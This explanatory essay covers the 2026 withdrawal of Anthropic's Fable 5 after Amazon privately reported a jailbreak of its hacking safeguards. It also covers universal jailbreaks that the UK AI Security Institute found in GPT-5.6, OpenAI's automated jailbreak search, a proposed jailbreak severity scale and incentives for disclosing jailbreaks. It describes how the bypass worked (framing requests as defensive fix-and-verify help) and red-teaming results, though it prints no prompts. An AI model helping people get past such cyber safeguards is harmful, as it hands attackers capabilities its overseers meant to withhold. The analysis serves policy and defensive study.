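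Amazon has not explained why it ran the tests. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it was unclear whether Amazon ran the tests in response (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, supplied much of its computing power, and was one of the first companies to get Mythos for defensive work. These ties gave Amazon a commercial interest in Anthropic's success, but they don't explain why it tested the model or show what Jassy expected the government to do. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some employees joked that their company had "snitched".

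### The government's case

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, wrote on X the day after the order to explain the administration's position. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused.

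After Anthropic called the jailbreak minor, Sacks replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also accused the company of inconsistency, since it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, which gave officials a reason to worry about any hole in those safeguards.

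A senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. That would mean the bypass worked, which Anthropic didn't deny, but it wouldn't show that the bypass gave attackers anything new. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said they never mentioned this suspicion in their talks with the company.

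Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. The order is hard to explain if CAISI already held that view on 12 June, but neither Kessler nor Anthropic has said when CAISI reached it.

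### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic said that recalling models over jailbreaks like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

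Anthropic also explained why bypassing its classifiers is not necessarily dangerous. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. For example, if the classifiers block 100 kinds of request and 60 of them are harmless, someone who gets one of those 60 through has bypassed the classifiers without obtaining anything harmful.

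These tests show that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, which were fairly easy to find. They don't rule out that the same technique might have let Fable 5 find harder flaws that only a Mythos-class model can detect. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in the report.

A better test would have used, say, 100 difficult flaws that no model had seen. If Fable 5 had found 30 of them with the jailbreak and Opus 4.8 had found five, the government would have had good reason to worry. If both had found five, Anthropic would have been right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

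### Moussouris and the open letter

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who now runs the consultancy Luta Security. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. In her view, the researchers hadn't bypassed the safeguards; they had asked for the help defenders need every day to find a flaw, fix it and check the fix.

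Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because a model that won't repair insecure code is less useful to defenders. She also drew on her experience with earlier export controls. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, added "intrusion software" to their control lists. The wording was so broad that it covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

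Anthropic chose Moussouris as its reviewer, so she wasn't neutral, though she had also advised the government, including the Commerce Department. According to an unnamed source quoted by Axios and again in *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", and consulting her may have made the dispute worse. Her politics don't determine whether she described the report correctly, and Anthropic's later account matches hers on most points.

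Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that American defenders would go without them while adversaries kept improving their own models. They added that Fable's safeguards were so strict that security professionals had joked about them on launch day.

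Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed without reading the report. Their letter is therefore good evidence that defenders valued these models, and of what other models could do, but it can't confirm what the Amazon researchers found. There is also some tension in the signers' case, because if the two models were no better than the alternatives, defenders could have switched easily. The signers could reply that the models were better for defence without being much better for attack, but they would need separate evidence for each half.

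### The cost of a fix

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says the remaining cases may produce information too vague to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Even if a classifier's mistakes are rare, they can interrupt many legitimate requests. Suppose that a million coding requests include 100 from attackers using Amazon's technique. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags an extra 1% of the rest will stop 99 malicious requests and interrupt about 10,000 more legitimate ones.

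Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this model can find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so an attacker looking for similarly easy flaws might get the same answer. The new classifier protects users mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, and Anthropic says it had no evidence of that.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris called the result friendly fire. She pointed out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they must rely on a public model that now routes more of their work to a weaker one. She also predicted that other American companies would tighten their safeguards to avoid similar treatment. OpenAI's next model blocks about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as its predecessors, but OpenAI attributes this to the model's greater abilities and to caution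 about new attacks.

### What was new

The US government used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using, which it had never done before. It did this through a private letter to one company. The Harvard Law Review blog described the move as withdrawing a technology globally through a secret letter, and noted that the law hasn't settled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets a reply.

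In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the legal and technical basis for the order. They wanted to know whether other models had the same ability, whether the government had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what would be enough to restore access. Kessler later confirmed that no other department had to approve the order. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

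The case also shows that a private report can lead to a product's withdrawal. When the unc0ver developers published an exploit for the newest version of iOS, owners kept their iPhones and got a patch nine days later. Amazon's researchers published nothing, so attackers did not at first learn the method from them, but every user lost access to Fable 5. The public learned how the method worked only because opponents of the ban described it.

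Defenders lost more than the general public did. The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations and had few safeguards to jailbreak. Those organisations were using it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The British MP Al Carns said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Attackers and defenders could both switch to other models, including foreign ones that US export controls don't reach, so the defenders' loss was serious only to the extent that Anthropic's models were better.

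Until June, a researcher deciding whether to report a jailbreak privately could assume that the worst outcome for users was a slow fix. Now a report might lead to the model's withdrawal. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government as a result. Researchers could become less open with the companies for the same reason.

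### GPT-5.6 and the universal jailbreaks

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The government asked OpenAI to limit the first release to approved partners, the first time it had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies got access on 26 June. The restrictions ended on about 8 July, and GPT-5.6 was broadly available the next day. A White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

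Testers had found much broader jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 than the one Amazon reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in each, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to make it less capable. OpenAI worked to block each one before the launch, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

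AISI could read OpenAI's exact rules and the reasoning of the program that monitors answers, and it saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker would have none of this information and would probably need much longer. AISI had also broken GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak that took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

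OpenAI ran an automated search for jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and the results show how much depends on the outer safeguards. With blocking turned off, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak the search found, almost the same as its score without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI added more protection. These results cover only one attack, and AISI's findings suggest that others would get further.

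Anthropic, by contrast, reported that its own staff and outsiders had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in 1,000 hours of testing, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The testers, time and access all differed, so we can't tell from these results which model was harder to break. But the results do show that the government had no simple rule against releasing models that people can jailbreak.

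Other differences could explain the outcomes. Officials said in June that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI had spent a month showing the government its model and had agreed to a limited release. AISI found its jailbreaks before the launch, when OpenAI could work on them without switching anything off. Anthropic had a worse relationship with the administration, and its critics in government thought it had dismissed the report too quickly. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

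The finders' rewards also differed. OpenAI named AISI in a public document and described how quickly it had succeeded but left out the prompts, so AISI got public credit before any criminal could use its work. The Amazon researchers became known mainly through their employer's phone calls.

### A scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

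Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get its level.

| Criterion | What gives a low or zero score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with widely available tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
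| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | The technique took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder has kept it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the final level, for instance if the company has no quick way to block the technique, but they can't lower it.

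Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by a huge number of programs. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw and attackers gain nothing from the model's help.

Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same work would also put Amazon's jailbreak at CJS-0. That rating is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale after losing its best product over this report. The scale would have made the argument in June clearer, because the two sides would have had to argue about capability gain, but they couldn't have used it to determine whether the technique worked on harder flaws.

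Measuring one model against others is also a problem when several companies release equally powerful models. If each company can say that its jailbroken model does no more than a rival's, every jailbreak scores low even though attackers have gained a great deal. Jailbreaks should therefore be compared with what attackers could do without jailbreaking any model that powerful.

### What the scale would reward

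Jailbreakers have mostly earned recognition for speed and striking screenshots. If peers and employers took CJS levels seriously, jailbreakers would get no credit for a recipe that anyone can find online, however early it appeared. They would have to run the same task on other models to show what the jailbreak added, which would make public claims much easier to judge.

The scale wouldn't end the race to be first, though, because a jailbreak's score could fall as rival models catch up. A new model's lead is greatest at launch, and Moussouris expects many foreign and open models to match Mythos within months. A jailbreak that scores CJS-3 in June could score zero by December without anyone fixing it.

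The scoring is sensible for a company deciding what to fix first, but two of the criteria would reward the wrong behaviour if people used the total to rank researchers' achievements. A technique that takes months of skilled work gets zero for discoverability, while an obvious one gets full marks. A researcher could also raise the score by posting the jailbreak publicly, because a public technique is more dangerous than a confidential one.

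Companies could avoid this by publishing two scores. The full score would determine how quickly they respond, and the second, based only on capability gain and breadth, would determine the finder's public credit. Finders would then gain nothing by publishing early. They might still seek the most dangerous output they could get to prove a large capability gain, so the rules would need to define how much evidence is enough.

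Anthropic invites jailbreak reports on HackerOne, where researchers are used to scores and rankings. Whether they come to value CJS levels will depend partly on whether outsiders trust Anthropic to grade jailbreaks of its own models.

### Pliny withholds a jailbreak

On 24 July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, who had posted his disputed Fable 5 jailbreak in June, said he had a universal jailbreak but would not release it because he feared "more model bans". It is unclear whether he has since released it or shown it to the company or an independent tester. The claim is unproven until someone else tests it.

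Pliny's fear was reasonable. CyberScoop reported that Amazon's jailbreak and a second researcher's claimed jailbreak had both alarmed the administration in June. It didn't name the second researcher, but Pliny had announced his own jailbreak within days of the launch and could well have thought his posts contributed to the ban.

The decision also fits what he says he wants. Before June, publishing a jailbreak brought him attention and gave other people freer use of a model, so nobody could tell which he valued more. Once a jailbreak could get the model withdrawn for everyone, the two aims conflicted. He gave up some recognition to protect access when he held back the prompt, which is better evidence that he believes in his cause than any of his launch-day posts.

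However, he could still get some credit from people who believed his announcement. If he had cared only about preventing a ban, he would have said nothing, since officials might react to the announcement as well as to the prompt. He may also have wanted to warn the public that bans discourage disclosure, which he could do only by speaking up.

Other jailbreakers can now make the same announcement without having found anything. A researcher who wants to be believed could post a hash of the prompt and let a trusted tester try it in private. That wouldn't remove the fear of a ban, because Amazon's report was also private and Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

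Even a small risk of a ban could keep such a finder quiet. In the publish-or-wait model, a private report with guaranteed credit is worth 15. A finder who values everyone's access to the AI model at 300 would keep the jailbreak secret once the chance of a ban exceeds 5%, and the company would have to find the weakness without their help. The number 300 is invented, and the two cases so far are too few to estimate the chance of a ban.
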